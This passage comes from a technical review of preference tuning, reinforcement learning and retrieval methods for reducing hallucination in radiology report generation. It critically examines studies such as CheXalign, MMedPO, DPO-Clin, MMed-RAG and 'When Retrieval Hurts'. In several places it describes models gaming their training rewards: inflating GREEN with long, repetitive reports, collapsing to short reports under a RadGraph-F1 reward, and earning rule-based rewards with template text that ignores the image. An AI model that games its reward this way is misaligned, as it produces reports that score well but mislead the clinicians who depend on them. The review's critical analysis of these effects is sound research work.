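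Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, explain where this formula comes from. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise a reward R(x, y) without moving too far from the starting model:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The best solution is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

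R(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise preferences, sets the probability that a judge prefers report y⁺ to report y⁻ at σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)). Z(x) is the same for both reports, so it cancels in the subtraction. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so developers do not need to train a separate reward model.

For example, before tuning, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training raises the preferred report's log-ratio to +2, making that report about 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected report's log-ratio to −3, making that one about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474.

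The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected reports. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss as any other pair with a difference of 5, even though the preferred report has become less likely. The loss also does not separate facts from style, so if the preferred reports are consistently longer or use different phrases, the model can reduce the loss by copying those features.

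### Suppressing invented comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* describes the first targeted use of DPO in a medical vision-language model. Banerjee and colleagues built 19,806 pairs of reports from MIMIC-CXR. In each pair, the rejected report was the radiologist's original, which mentioned a comparison with a prior exam, and the preferred report was GPT-4's edited version with the comparison removed.

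The two reports often share most of their lines. The standard loss lowers the probability of correct lines in the rejected report along with the unwanted ones, so the researchers also tried multiplying the log-probabilities of unrelated lines by a factor γ. Setting γ = 1 gives standard DPO, and γ = 0 ignores the unrelated lines. They tested each version on 1,383 studies, and a radiologist or radiology resident checked the reports for 33 of them.

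| Version | Lines per report mentioning an earlier scan | Reports mentioning an earlier scan | RadGraph-F1 | Reports with a major error (33 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.34 | 51.6% | 20.1 | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on the cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 26.0 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 19.4 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 17.5 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 19.7 | 70% |

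DPO cut the number of these lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, based on a search for 43 terms such as "stable" and "new", which tends to overcount. In the 33 studies that people checked, the average fell from 0.97 lines per study to between 0.30 and 0.52, a factor of 1.9 to 3.2.

RadGraph-F1 did not change significantly with γ at 1 or 0, but it fell significantly with γ = 0.5, the version with the fewest invented comparisons. That version also had major errors, which could affect a patient's care, in about 28 of the 33 reports, compared with 21 before tuning. Banerjee and colleagues call this a slight loss of accuracy, which understates an increase of about seven reports with major errors, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

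They also conclude that the DPO loss is necessary, because fine-tuning on the same cleaned reports barely reduced references to earlier scans. But incomplete cleaning may be a simpler explanation. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of these references, leaving an average of 1.17 lines with them in each cleaned training report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, roughly the rate in its training text. Better cleaning might have made ordinary fine-tuning work. The experiment still shows that DPO can succeed with poorly cleaned text, since it learns from the difference between the original and cleaned reports.

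Preference tuning can stop a model from mentioning something without improving its predictions. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with models that predict cognitive decline. The tuning treated any output that mentioned MRI findings as rejected, even if no one had verified that the findings were false. After tuning, the model never mentioned MRI findings in a separate group of patients. But its score in all three test conditions stayed below 0.728, the best score without preference tuning.

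### Letting an automatic score choose

Hein and colleagues used automatic scores to build preference pairs that could address errors of any kind. For each training X-ray, the model generated four reports. The researchers scored each one against the radiologist's report, using either GREEN, a model-graded score, or BERTScore, a text-similarity score. The highest-scoring report became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected example.

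Preference tuning raised CheXagent's average across four CheXbert F1 scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set from 47.9 to 51.4 with GREEN as judge and to 53.7 with BERTScore. The larger gain with BERTScore is surprising, because it is a poor measure of whether a report is correct. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model over-optimised GREEN, learning to raise the score in ways that did not improve the reports.

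Report length supports this explanation. When the researchers used GREEN to choose the training settings, DPO increased CheXagent's average report from 55.8 words to 140.2. Most of the extra text was repetition. They then divided the score by the report's relative length:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(generated length / reference length, 1)

A report twice as long as the radiologist's therefore gets half the score. Choosing settings with this version reduced the average length to 68.7 words. However, the researchers did not rebuild the pairs, in which the preferred reports were about 7% longer than the rejected ones. Adding a length term to the DPO loss reduced the average to 53.5 words, but CheXbert F1 was then 48.1, barely higher than before tuning.

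The benefit was smaller for CheXagent-2, a stronger model. Its average CheXbert F1 rose from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN as the judge but fell slightly to 55.0 with BERTScore. DPO did not change either model's average accuracy on six other chest X-ray tasks, although CheXagent-2's accuracy at visual question answering fell from 83.2% to 80.5% with GREEN as the judge.

F1 combines false findings and omissions, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from fewer false findings. In one example, CheXagent-2 missed small pleural effusions before tuning and reported them correctly afterwards. But the new report also called the heart "enlarged but stable", which implies an earlier scan. When the judge scores overall quality, tuning does little to discourage any one type of hallucination.

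### Inserted errors and hidden lesions

A model learns little from an obviously absurd rejected report, such as one describing a gallstone in the lung. In *MMedPO* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues try to create more realistic rejected answers. They sample several answers from the model, and GPT-4o picks the one that most clearly conflicts with the correct answer. If none is wrong enough, GPT-4o inserts errors into the correct answer.

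The researchers build a second set of pairs by adding noise to the area of the image where a tool called MedKLIP locates the likely lesion. The correct answer with the original image is the preferred example, and the same answer with the noisy image is the rejected one. The margin grows when the answer becomes more likely with the lesion visible than with it hidden. Training on these pairs directly rewards use of the image, but it also lowers the probability of true statements about the unchanged parts of the noisy image.

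Each pair has a clinical weight, s, which multiplies its loss. For the text pairs, several medical language models rate the rejected answer's clinical relevance from 0 to 1. Each model receives the previous rating and can accept or replace it. If they do not agree within five rounds, the weight comes from the average rating. For the image pairs, the weight comes from MedKLIP's confidence in its detection of the lesion. The researchers rescale the weights and limit them to between 0.75 and 1.25, so no pair counts more than 1.67 times as much as another.

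The weighting helped most on IU-Xray, where it raised the average report score for the image pairs from 19.30 to 25.00. On MIMIC-CXR it raised the score only from 7.17 to 7.24. On IU-Xray, adding noise to the whole image worked almost as well as hiding the lesion specifically, with a score of 24.88.

In Zhu and colleagues' results tables, MMedPO beats the best rival on each measure by an average of about 4% for question answering and 16% for report generation. They claim gains of 14.2% and 51.7% over the best earlier preference methods, but the tables support neither figure. The 16% average comes from the following scores, where BLEU is the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4.

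| Dataset and score | LLaVA-Med before tuning | Standard DPO | Best rival | MMedPO | Gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray, BLEU | 14.6 | 16.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 11.9% |
| IU-Xray, ROUGE-L | 10.3 | 13.0 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 14.8% |
| IU-Xray, METEOR | 11.0 | 17.1 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 10.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR, BLEU | 11.1 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 13.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 15.0% |
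| MIMIC-CXR, METEOR | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 27.9% |

The best competing methods, FiSAO and POVID, were designed for ordinary photographs. In the paper's text, the gains are 61.9% on IU-Xray and 26.0% on MIMIC-CXR. Their average, 44%, doesn't match the headline figure either. When all the methods start from a model already fine-tuned on the dataset, the IU-Xray gain is under 1%.

All three report scores measure overlap in wording, so the table provides very little evidence about hallucination. Better evidence for MMedPO comes from a rival team, which applied it to another model and measured clinical scores.

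### Correcting the facts but keeping the wording

DPO can reward style when the preferred report is a radiologist's and the rejected one is the model's, because the two differ in phrasing as well as in facts. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) presents DPO-Clin, a method that avoids this by giving both reports the same style.

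A program extracts the medical entities from the model's report and the radiologist's report and matches them by meaning. It then lists which entities the model got right, invented, missed, or gave the wrong status, such as "present" instead of "absent". GPT-4o uses this list to correct the model's report while otherwise keeping its wording. If the model wrote "The heart is enlarged" and the radiologist wrote "Cardiac silhouette within normal limits", the preferred version might be "The heart is not enlarged."

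The method also adds a second image, x₂, for which the model's original report would have been correct. The program searches the training set for X-rays whose reports match it on every entity, and picks the one that looks most like the patient's X-ray, x₁. If y₁ is the corrected report and y₂ the original, the loss is

L = L_DPO(x₁, y₁, y₂) + L_DPO(x₂, y₂, y₁)

The preferred report for one image is the rejected report for the other. If tuning shifted the model's preference between the two reports by the same amount for both images, the two margins would be m and −m, and the total loss could not fall below its starting value of 2 log 2. The model therefore has to use the image to reduce the loss.

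Another set of pairs targets findings that the model gets right but is unsure about. The program replaces each of these findings with the model's second choice and uses the result as the rejected report.

On MIMIC-CXR, DPO-Clin raised R2GenGPT's averaged CheXbert F1 from 38.9 to 43.7, and MMedPO raised it to 42.0. Standard DPO with the new text pairs also reached 42.0, so DPO-Clin's second image seems to add 1.7 points. RadGraph-F1 rose from 26.0 to 29.7 with DPO-Clin and to 28.1 with MMedPO. RadGraph-F1 and RaTEScore are less independent tests of DPO-Clin, because it uses RadGraph to check some of its altered reports and extracts entities with a model made for RaTEScore.

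The experiments also show that tuning on preferences written by a language model can make a model worse. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the reports without the entity list, tuning lowered the pooled CheXbert F1 of a stronger model, RADAR, from 62.7 to 61.5. With the list, tuning raised it to 64.5. The full method also skips pairs when the program finds no factual error to correct or no suitable second image.

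MMedPO limits this risk by always using the dataset's own answer as the preferred one, so GPT-4o's mistakes can affect only the rejected answer. But if GPT-4o inserts a finding that is in the image and that the radiologist left out, the model being trained learns to avoid a true statement. The language models that set the weights cannot detect this error because they are not given the image.

### Reinforcement learning with clinical rewards

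DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. In the newer reinforcement learning methods, the model writes fresh reports throughout training and a program scores each one. Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several reports for the same X-ray. The program converts each report's reward R into an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

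For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes reports with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, an updated RadVLM, with four rewards. One reward, RadCliQ, combines several scores, including BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and a comparison of CheXbert labels. Another, GLEU, measures word overlap.

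| Reward | Average length in characters | CheXbert F1, pooled | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 207 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 alone cut the reports to less than half their length and greatly lowered their CheXbert score. Over-optimisation can therefore produce very short reports as well as long ones. Gundersen and colleagues used GREEN as an independent check because none of the rewards included it. The gain under the RadCliQ reward is convincing because the GREEN score rose while the reports became shorter.

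*REVA-PO* (2026) gives another example of how RadGraph-F1 can fail as a reward. A meaningless string of common medical terms can score higher than a readable and more useful report. Training on BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, gave better results on the other language and clinical measures.

Rewards based on fixed rules can also be easy for a model to earn without reading the image. *DobicVLM* (2026) gives 30% of the reward for correct section headings, 30% for mentioning a list of anatomical terms and 5% for staying within a length range. A template report could earn that 65% whatever the X-ray showed. The remaining 35% depends on word overlap with the radiologist's conclusions.

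In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft went further in combining rewards, training UniRG-CXR on text-similarity scores, clinical scores and an error count from a language model. By that error count, 21.3% of its reports had at most one error, compared with 16.1% for MedVersa and 3.1% for MedGemma, two other medical models. This lead could be over-optimisation, because the reward included the same type of error count.

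Liu and colleagues therefore also asked four radiologists to judge reports against the X-rays. The radiologists found fewer clinically significant false findings and fewer omissions in UniRG-CXR's reports than in those from GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa. This is stronger evidence than any automatic score, because the researchers counted the two types of error separately and did not rely on the reference report. But the other models differed in training data and design, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning.

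A single reward for a whole report gives the model little information about which finding was wrong. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) makes this criticism and also trains the model to better represent difficult abnormalities in the image. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives more weight to rare findings, which a model could otherwise ignore with little effect on its average reward. For 3D CT scans, *Astra* (2026) reports that detailed rewards worked better than sparse ones based only on the diagnosis.

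### Losing real findings

Most of these methods treat the radiologist's report as complete, so a judge such as GREEN can penalise a true finding that the radiologist left out. Tuning then makes the model less likely to mention similar findings. Part of any drop in apparent hallucinations may therefore come from the model omitting true findings.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces PU-DPO, a method that edits the model's own report to make two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. The training is designed to stop gaps in the radiologists' reports from determining which version the model learns to prefer. PU-DPO detected more findings across several conditions, including findings missing from the original reports, in tests on partly simulated data and on X-rays with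 expert-reviewed labels.

A model that detects more findings can also report more false ones, and the right balance depends on how a hospital uses the reports. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) adds a setting that users can change after training to favour either precision or recall.

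## Does retrieval supply evidence or import other patients' findings?

Retrieval does both. Reports from similar cases help a model name findings it would otherwise miss, but a model not trained to use them also copies other patients' findings. Preference tuning can make a model more selective about how it uses these reports when it answers yes-or-no questions, but there is much less evidence that this works for full reports.

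### How retrieval works

A developer first builds a store, usually of X-rays and their reports. An encoder converts each stored item into a vector, called an embedding. When a new X-ray arrives, the encoder embeds it too, and a search program ranks the stored items by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program adds the text of the k most similar reports to the prompt, and the model then writes its own report. The retrieved text can influence every token the model writes, whether or not that text agrees with the image.

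Saji, Shamsudeen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced vision language framework for medical report generation using agent-based retrieval*, built a simple retrieval system. The R2Gen model drafts a report, a search finds similar cases, and the language model Zephyr 7B rewrites the draft using the reports from those cases. A hospital can add cases by updating the index, without retraining R2Gen. But Zephyr 7B receives only text, so it cannot check a retrieved finding against the X-ray. The system scored higher than R2Gen on word overlap, but Saji and colleagues say this is not direct evidence of clinical correctness.

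Developers usually train the encoder by contrastive learning. In a batch of N image-report pairs, let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and report j. The loss for the images is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ)]

The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own report and further from the other reports in the batch. A second loss does the same for each report, and training minimizes the average of the two. This method treats all the other reports as wrong matches, even those that describe the same disease. The loss does not directly require two patients with the same disease to have similar embeddings.

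The store can also contain textbooks, guidelines or a knowledge graph (a network of medical facts). A textbook passage can correct a model that lists asthma as a cause of lung consolidation, as in the MedHEval example, but it cannot show whether this patient has consolidation. Another patient's report is indirect evidence on that question, and it is useful only if similar X-rays tend to share findings.

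### How MMed-RAG works

*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to make retrieval reliable. It adds three components to the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5.

The first component picks a retriever to suit the image. A classifier labels the image as radiology, pathology or ophthalmology, with 99.83% accuracy, and passes it to a retriever trained only on that type. On yes-or-no questions about IU-Xray images, accuracy was 75.5% without retrieval and 84.8% with the specialised retriever. With retrievers trained on all the image types together, it ranged from 72.1% to 79.1%, so a poor retriever can lower accuracy.

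Next, a cut-off rule decides how many reports to keep. If Sᵢ is the similarity of the i-th report in the ranking, the program calculates

uᵢ = log(Sᵢ / Sᵢ₊₁)

and discards everything after report i once uᵢ exceeds a threshold γ. Suppose the similarities are 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60. The log-ratios are about 0.01, 0.01 and 0.26, so with γ = 0.1 the program keeps three reports. The rule responds only to a sudden drop. If all the retrieved reports are equally unsuitable, it keeps them all, and it always keeps the top one.

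The last component is preference tuning. Xia and colleagues run the model with and without retrieved text and build pairs from three situations:

| Purpose of the pair | When the program creates it | Preferred output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the image | The model is right with the patient's image and the retrieved text, and still right when an unrelated, noisy image replaces the patient's | Correct answer, with the patient's image | The same answer, with the noisy image |
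| Use helpful text | The model is right with the retrieved text and wrong without it | Correct answer | Answer given without the text |
| Resist misleading text | The model is right without the retrieved text and wrong with it | Correct answer | Answer given with the text |

Each image pair combines the same answer with a real image and a noisy one. The DPO loss therefore rewards the model for making the answer more likely with the real image than with the noisy one, much as MMedPO does with hidden lesions. The team collected 4,836 pairs for radiology questions but only 701 for radiology reports.

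### Which parts of MMed-RAG matter?

Xia and colleagues added the components one at a time. In the table, the question score averages accuracy, F1 and AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates "yes" from "no" cases). The report score averages three measures of word overlap. Harvard-FairVLMed is a dataset of eye images.

| Version | IU-Xray, questions | IU-Xray, reports | Harvard-FairVLMed, questions | Harvard-FairVLMed, reports |
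|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 69.0 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 13.4 |
| + specialised retriever | 77.1 | 13.2 | 72.7 | 15.9 |
| + cut-off rule | 79.6 | 17.9 | 75.7 | 17.2 |
| + preference tuning | 85.8 | 29.8 | 87.2 | 20.4 |

Preference tuning gave the largest gain on IU-Xray reports and on the eye questions. Some of that gain may have little to do with retrieval, because the preferred answer always comes from the dataset, and tuning therefore also teaches the model the dataset's usual answers and phrasing. The ablation does not include a version with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, which would have shown how much this contributed.

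Another ablation left out one type of pair at a time. With all three types, the IU-Xray scores were 85.6 for questions and 29.7 for reports.

| Pairs left out | IU-Xray, questions | IU-Xray, reports |
|---|---|---|
| Use the image | 83.6 | 25.8 |
| Use helpful text | 83.0 | 24.5 |
| Resist misleading text | 82.6 | 22.7 |

In Xia and colleagues' results, the two kinds of text pair together scored higher on both datasets than the image pairs combined with the misleading-text pairs. This contradicts their statement that the latter is the best combination of two. Learning when to trust the retrieved text seems to matter at least as much as learning to use the image.

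The headline gain for report generation, 69.1% over the original model, is weak evidence about hallucination because it is measured by word overlap. Even the overlap scores moved in opposite directions on MIMIC-CXR, where BLEU rose from 12.1 to 23.3 while ROUGE-L fell from 13.1 to 12.3. The retrieved reports also come from the same dataset's training set, and reports from one hospital share many phrases, so a model could raise its word overlap by copying another patient's report.

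### Finding better cases and using them better

*RULE* (2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes a simpler form of this tuning. Its preference pairs come from cases where the model made a mistake by relying too heavily on retrieved text. Tuning reduced the error rate by an average of 42.9% and the over-reliance rate by 47.3%. MMed-RAG adds the separate retrievers for each image type and the pairs that reward use of the image.

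FactMM-RAG, described in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation* (2024), changes the retriever instead. It uses RadGraph to extract the entities and relations in each report, then finds pairs of reports that state similar facts. It trains the encoder to place each X-ray near the reports that match its own. X-rays from two patients with the same findings should then have similar embeddings, which ordinary contrastive training does not ensure.

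Retrievers are usually tested on recall@5, the share of images whose own report appears among the top five results. In practice, a new patient has no report yet, so the retriever needs to find other patients with the same findings. Recall@5 does not measure this ability well, because a retriever can score well by recognising details that have no bearing on the diagnosis.

Visual retrieval gives the model similar X-rays as well as their reports, so it can compare them with the patient's image. *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on RadFM with 9,411 yes-or-no questions about whether a MIMIC-CXR patient had a given condition. A language model produced the reference answers from the radiologists' reports.

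| Input to RadFM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's X-ray only | 0.921 | 0.206 | 0.381 |
| + text of five similar cases | 0.760 | 0.943 | 0.711 |
| + text and images of five similar cases | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.721 |
| + text and images, after fine-tuning | 0.790 | 0.921 | 0.751 |

Most of the gain comes from the text, and the images add only 0.01 to F1. The main change is that RadFM missed fewer conditions, although Chu and colleagues present the result as a reduction in hallucination. The share of its "yes" answers that were wrong rose from about 8% to 23%. It also answered "yes" far more often, so the precision and recall figures imply roughly 15 times as many false positives. This estimate is uncertain because the reported F1 scores do not match the precision and recall beside them, which suggests that the researchers averaged the results in some other way.

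Chu and colleagues also used retrieval to correct reports. Their program lists every disease named in a draft report or in the similar cases' reports, then queries the model about each one, with the patient's X-ray and the similar cases as input. Llama 3.1 70B rewrites the draft to match the answers. RadGraph-F1 rose from 0.163 to 0.194. Checking other patients' findings before they enter the report is safer than pasting the text straight into the prompt, but the input for each check includes those patients' reports, which can still bias the answer.

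### Adding textbooks and knowledge graphs

*HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) searches both patient reports and medical literature. Its store holds about 1.1 million radiology image-report pairs, along with eye and pathology images, research articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a knowledge graph. An image encoder trained on reports is poorly suited to searching textbooks, so another model reads the image and question and writes separate search queries for each source. The researchers then tune the answering model on preference pairs like MMed-RAG's, extended to cover documents as well as reports.

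On OMVQA-Rad, a set of radiology questions with no training portion, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.4% with both sources. It was 75.1% without the patient reports and 74.2% without the documents. Chen and colleagues conclude that both sources are important. However, the version without documents did slightly worse than the original model, which suggests that accuracy may instead have dropped because a model tuned to expect both sources does badly when one is missing, as MAIRA-2 did without earlier scans.

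Textbooks were the most valuable of the five text sources on these questions. Removing them lowered accuracy to 75.2%, while removing research articles or guidelines lowered it by only about one point.

Retrieved patient reports seem more useful than retrieved documents for writing reports. Chen and colleagues ran several earlier methods on the same model, Lingshu-7B, and scored the resulting MIMIC-CXR reports with RaTEScore, which compares clinical entities. Lingshu-7B scored 53.3 without retrieval. Four methods that retrieve patient reports scored between 56.3 and 57.8, while two that retrieve documents scored 53.7 and 56.1. HeteroRAG scored 60.7. These scores are better evidence than word overlap that similar cases improve a report's clinical content, but RaTEScore does not separate false findings from omissions.

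General medical text can also mislead a model. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed answers to 200 text-only medical questions. Only 22% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant. Adding retrieved passages reduced the factual accuracy of the answers by up to 6%, and the models cited irrelevant passages nearly twice as often as relevant ones. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search queries improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on two harder question sets by 12% and 8.2%. Part of the problem is therefore the search, which developers can improve without changing the model.

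HalluciGuard-eye uses a knowledge graph and no other patients' reports. Wu, Ai and Wu (2026), in *HalluciGuard-eye*, built a graph of 47,832 medical entities and 156,294 relations from eye-care guidelines and literature. The system writes five candidate answers, using facts from the graph as it writes. It then ranks them by

log P(answer) + 0.3 × image alignment + 0.4 × grounding

where P(answer) is the model's own probability for the answer. Image alignment measures how well the answer fits the picture, and grounding measures how closely its claims match facts in the graph.

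On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs, 22.2% of the full system's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 29.8% without the graph and 38.4% for LLaVA-Med. The rate was lowest when the system followed links two steps through the graph. Following them four steps found slightly more of the important evidence but raised the rate to 23.6%.

For these rates, Wu and colleagues use an unusual definition, counting a claim as a hallucination only if it has both a low image-alignment score and no supporting path in the graph. A false claim that this patient's eye has a lesion typical of the disease could therefore go uncounted, because the graph supports it in general. The system also selects its answers partly by these two kinds of score, so the measure favours it over its competitors.

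A separate experiment gives more convincing evidence that the system as a whole helps. Twenty-four ophthalmologists judged 480 cases with and without the system, and their serious decision errors fell from 11.5% to 6.9% when they used it. But the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the knowledge graph.

### What happens when the retrieved cases do not match?

Most of these experiments measure how much retrieval helps when it works as intended. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, also measured what happens when it fails. They used 100 MIMIC-CXR studies and a separate pool of 400 studies from other patients. For each X-ray, BiomedCLIP found the three most similar studies from that pool, and LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, wrote a report. The researchers did no further training.

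LLaVA-1.5 generated three reports for each X-ray: one from the image alone, one with the three similar reports in the prompt, and one with reports chosen to share no abnormal findings with the patient's. The researchers labeled all the reports with CheXbert. They counted a retrieval-induced hallucination when a finding appeared in the output and in a retrieved report but not in the patient's reference report.

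| Reports in the prompt | CheXbert F1 | Outputs with any hallucination | Outputs with a retrieval-induced hallucination | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Similar | 0.402 | 80% | 76% | 0.74 |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 98% | 98% | 0.78 |

Giving the model similar reports doubled its F1 score, and in 55 of the 100 imaging studies, retrieval recovered a true finding the model had missed using the image alone. But the share of outputs with a hallucination also rose from 32% to 80%, so a developer who looked only at F1 would conclude that retrieval had made the model safer. Mismatched reports cut F1 to about a fifth of what it was without retrieval.

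In one study, a model given only the image reported no disease, matching the reference report. When it was also given similar reports, it added a lung lesion. When it was given mismatched reports instead, it added six unsupported findings.

Some of this overlap could be coincidence, because three full reports mention many findings. To estimate how much, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only outputs with the retrieved reports, which the model had not received. The overlap rate was 0.18, far below 0.76 and 0.98. This control is somewhat too lenient, because only 32% of the image-only outputs contained any unsupported finding, so the chance rate could not have exceeded 0.32. If a longer prompt by itself makes the model list more findings, the true chance rate would be higher than 0.18.

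The copied wording is stronger evidence that the model draws on other patients' reports. With similar reports in the prompt, 95% of outputs contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own. This rose to 100% with mismatched reports and fell to zero without retrieval. The longest copied run in each output had a median length of 17 words, and one reached 70.

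The copied text included details that could belong only to another patient. One output described "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT", and others mentioned a central line or a missing right breast. CheXbert has no categories for a goiter or a missing breast, so the hallucination rates do not include these two errors.

### Why does a similarity threshold fail?

Of the 100 studies, 28 had no disease label, and for 24 of those 28, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues argue that BiomedCLIP's similarity mostly reflects anatomy and how the hospital took the image, rather than disease. X-rays of two people of similar build, taken in the same position, may have similar embeddings even if only one person is ill.

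The 24 out of 28 result supports this explanation less strongly than it seems to. If 28% of the pool was also normal, three random reports would include an abnormal one about 98% of the time, or for 27 of the 28 studies. BiomedCLIP would then have done slightly better than chance, and much of the problem may come from having few normal cases in the pool. Adding more might help even with the same retriever.

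Discarding retrieved reports whose similarity falls below a threshold is unlikely to help much, because the scores barely differed between harmful and harmless cases. The top match had an average similarity of 0.944 when retrieval caused a hallucination and 0.941 when it did not. When the researchers divided the studies into four groups from least to most similar, the rates of retrieval-induced hallucination were 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.84. All the top scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.860 to 0.979.

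Idoko and colleagues then compared this with filtering by disease labels. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, J, which is the number of labels two reports share divided by the number that appear in either. If the patient has effusion and edema and a retrieved report lists effusion and pneumonia, J is 1/3. That report would pass a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.4.

| Filter | Reports kept | Unsupported findings in kept reports | Share of the patient's findings covered | Normal studies with no abnormal report left |
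|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 13 of 28 |
| J at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 28 of 28 |
| J at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 28 of 28 |
| No labels the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 |

A threshold of J = 0.2 removes 61% of the unsupported findings and keeps all the useful coverage. Taking the most similar report and filtering by labels at J = 0.4 both keep about one report per study, but the label filter leaves about a third as many unsupported findings and covers more of the true ones.

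These filters use labels from the patient's reference report, which is not available when the model has to write that report. Some of the benefit is also guaranteed, because removing reports that disagree with the reference must reduce disagreement with it. The results are an upper limit on what a real filter could achieve. The researchers only counted the findings left in the retrieved reports and did not have the model write new outputs from the filtered set.

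Replacing the reference labels with labels from the model's own image-only report reduced coverage to 0.16, because that report missed so many findings. A practical version would need a separate chest X-ray classifier, and the filter could discard a helpful report if the classifier missed a disease.

The study's small scale and choice of model also limit its conclusions. The 100 test studies come from 27 patients, so they are not independent. A pool of 400 reports offers few good matches, and a larger one would probably work better. LLaVA-1.5 is not a radiology model and missed most findings in every condition, so it may have relied on the retrieved text more than a specialised model would. The result applies most directly to a hospital that adds a few hundred old reports to a general model, which is one of the cheapest ways to set up retrieval.

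### Do trained systems avoid the problem?

MMed-RAG's tuning targets the same behaviour and seems to help. Xia and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions about eye images. In one test, they replaced the patient's image with an unrelated, noisy one and looked at the questions LLaVA-Med then got wrong. Adding text retrieved for the original image made 55.1% of these answers correct, so the model must have taken the correct answers from the text. After tuning, the figure fell to 28.2%.

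That test is somewhat artificial, because the text is the only useful information left when the image is noise. Their other test is closer to the situation Idoko and colleagues studied. It measures the share of all wrong answers that had been right before the retrieved text was added, and tuning reduced that share from 43.3% to 8.4%.

| Model | Right answers taken from text when the image is noise | Errors caused by retrieved text |
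|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 55.1% | 43.3% |
| MMed-RAG | 28.2% | 8.4% |
| Med-Flamingo | 60.2% | 33.7% |
| miniGPT-Med | 56.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-4o, a general model not tuned for this task, relied on the retrieved text less than MMed-RAG did when the image was noise, but retrieved text still caused about a quarter of GPT-4o's errors. The copying reported in *When Retrieval Hurts* may therefore be partly a weakness of small, older models.

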